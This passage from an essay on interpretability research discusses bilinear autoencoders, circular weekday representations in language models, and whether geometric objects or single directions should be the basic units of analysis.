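Searching for groups after training would be unnecessary if the autoencoder learned them from the start. The block-sparse autoencoders of Fel and colleagues and of Dalili and Mahdavi do this by giving each unit several directions. Bilinear autoencoders, the subject of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) and of Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change what a latent measures instead. The value of a latent is a weighted sum of squares:

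z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a direction in activation space, and each weight λ can be positive or negative. If v₁ and v₂ are the axes of the weekday plane and both weights are 1, then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every day. A single latent can therefore detect any weekday, which an ordinary latent can't do when the circle is centred on the origin. If the second weight is −1, the latent responds when the first direction is present without the second.

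The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in the activation rather than the activation itself. An activation and its negative have the same products, so they produce the same latent values. If a network stores one concept as both a direction and its opposite, one latent can represent it instead of two. But if hot and cold lay at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, the latent would have the same value for both.

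Dooms and colleagues write that a latent with two directions can compactly capture a circle. This is true in that the directions span the right plane. But the weekday latent above has the same value every day, so its contribution to the reconstruction never changes. That leaves half of the squared size of the products unexplained, and two more latents are needed to reconstruct them fully. Researchers must either look at those other latents or project the activation onto v₁ and v₂ to find out which day it is.

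Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the atomic version, each latent has one direction. In the composite version, each latent combines a few directions from a shared set, and in the quadratic version, a latent can have any number of directions. The quadratic version reconstructed best and the atomic version worst in every layer they tested. This order is unsurprising because each more flexible version includes the stricter ones as special cases.

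In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, and many needed only one. The quadratic version's latents used many more, so the low-dimensional shapes depend partly on the limit that the composite version imposes.

Some of the shapes are easy to interpret. One latent responds to "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici, and these examples lie between the English "of" in Joan of Arc and unrelated uses of "de". Another latent is positive for "for" in "for example" and negative for "for" elsewhere. Dooms and colleagues picked these examples by hand. They leave causal tests to future work, so it is unclear whether Qwen uses the shapes.

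Between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the dictionaries as a whole agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This fits the idea that different dictionaries divide up the same space in different ways. But the 90% is for the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show that the subspace for any one concept was the same.

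### What the units could be

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects, as well as individual directions, as basic units. Their view gives a single explanation for why latents change between training runs, labels are only partly informative, and steering works only in some places. It also fits the experiments in which moving an activation along a curve changed a model's output in an orderly way.

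It is often unclear where one geometric object ends and another begins. Dalili and Mahdavi found days, months, years and seasons in different regions of one six-dimensional group in GPT-2. These could be one object or four. A defender could reply that interventions can settle such cases. If moving an activation from Monday to Tuesday does not change predictions about months and seasons, the days are a separate object, whichever group an autoencoder puts them in.

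Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. For example, a latent for "blue square" is convenient for finding pictures of blue squares, while separate latents for "blue" and "square" are better for explaining how a network handles colour. The success of Jørgensen and Hansen's supervised selection also supports choosing latents by how well they perform.

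For curved concepts, though, perhaps no available dictionary size is suitable. A larger dictionary may divide the weekday circle more finely than a smaller one, but neither is sure to have two axes that cover every day. Learning such axes may require a different training objective. A feature's usefulness for a task is also weak evidence about how the model works. Replacing the character count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed where it broke lines, which is a fact about the model regardless of the researchers' task. Leask and colleagues could accept both points, since they also encourage researchers to look for canonical units by other methods.

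A third position is that directions remain adequate for discrete concepts. Text either contains Arabic script or it doesn't, so that concept may have no curve to find. Goodfire still considers autoencoders useful for decomposing activations as long as researchers remember their limits, and Dooms and colleagues observe that dominant concepts are often approximately linear. Even the weekdays in Llama behave more like seven separate directions than a continuous ring.

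The arrangement of discrete values can still matter. The sum of Monday's and Wednesday's directions, like their average, points toward Tuesday. Seven separate labels don't capture this, so someone who treated the days as independent units would expect a mixture of Monday and Wednesday instead.

A defender of directions can reply that such sums may be rare in ordinary text. Even when a sentence left two days possible, Llama's activation was not the sum of both days' directions at full strength. So separate directions may be good enough for reading the activations a model normally produces. They are less reliable for steering, where researchers create activations that the model might never produce by itself.
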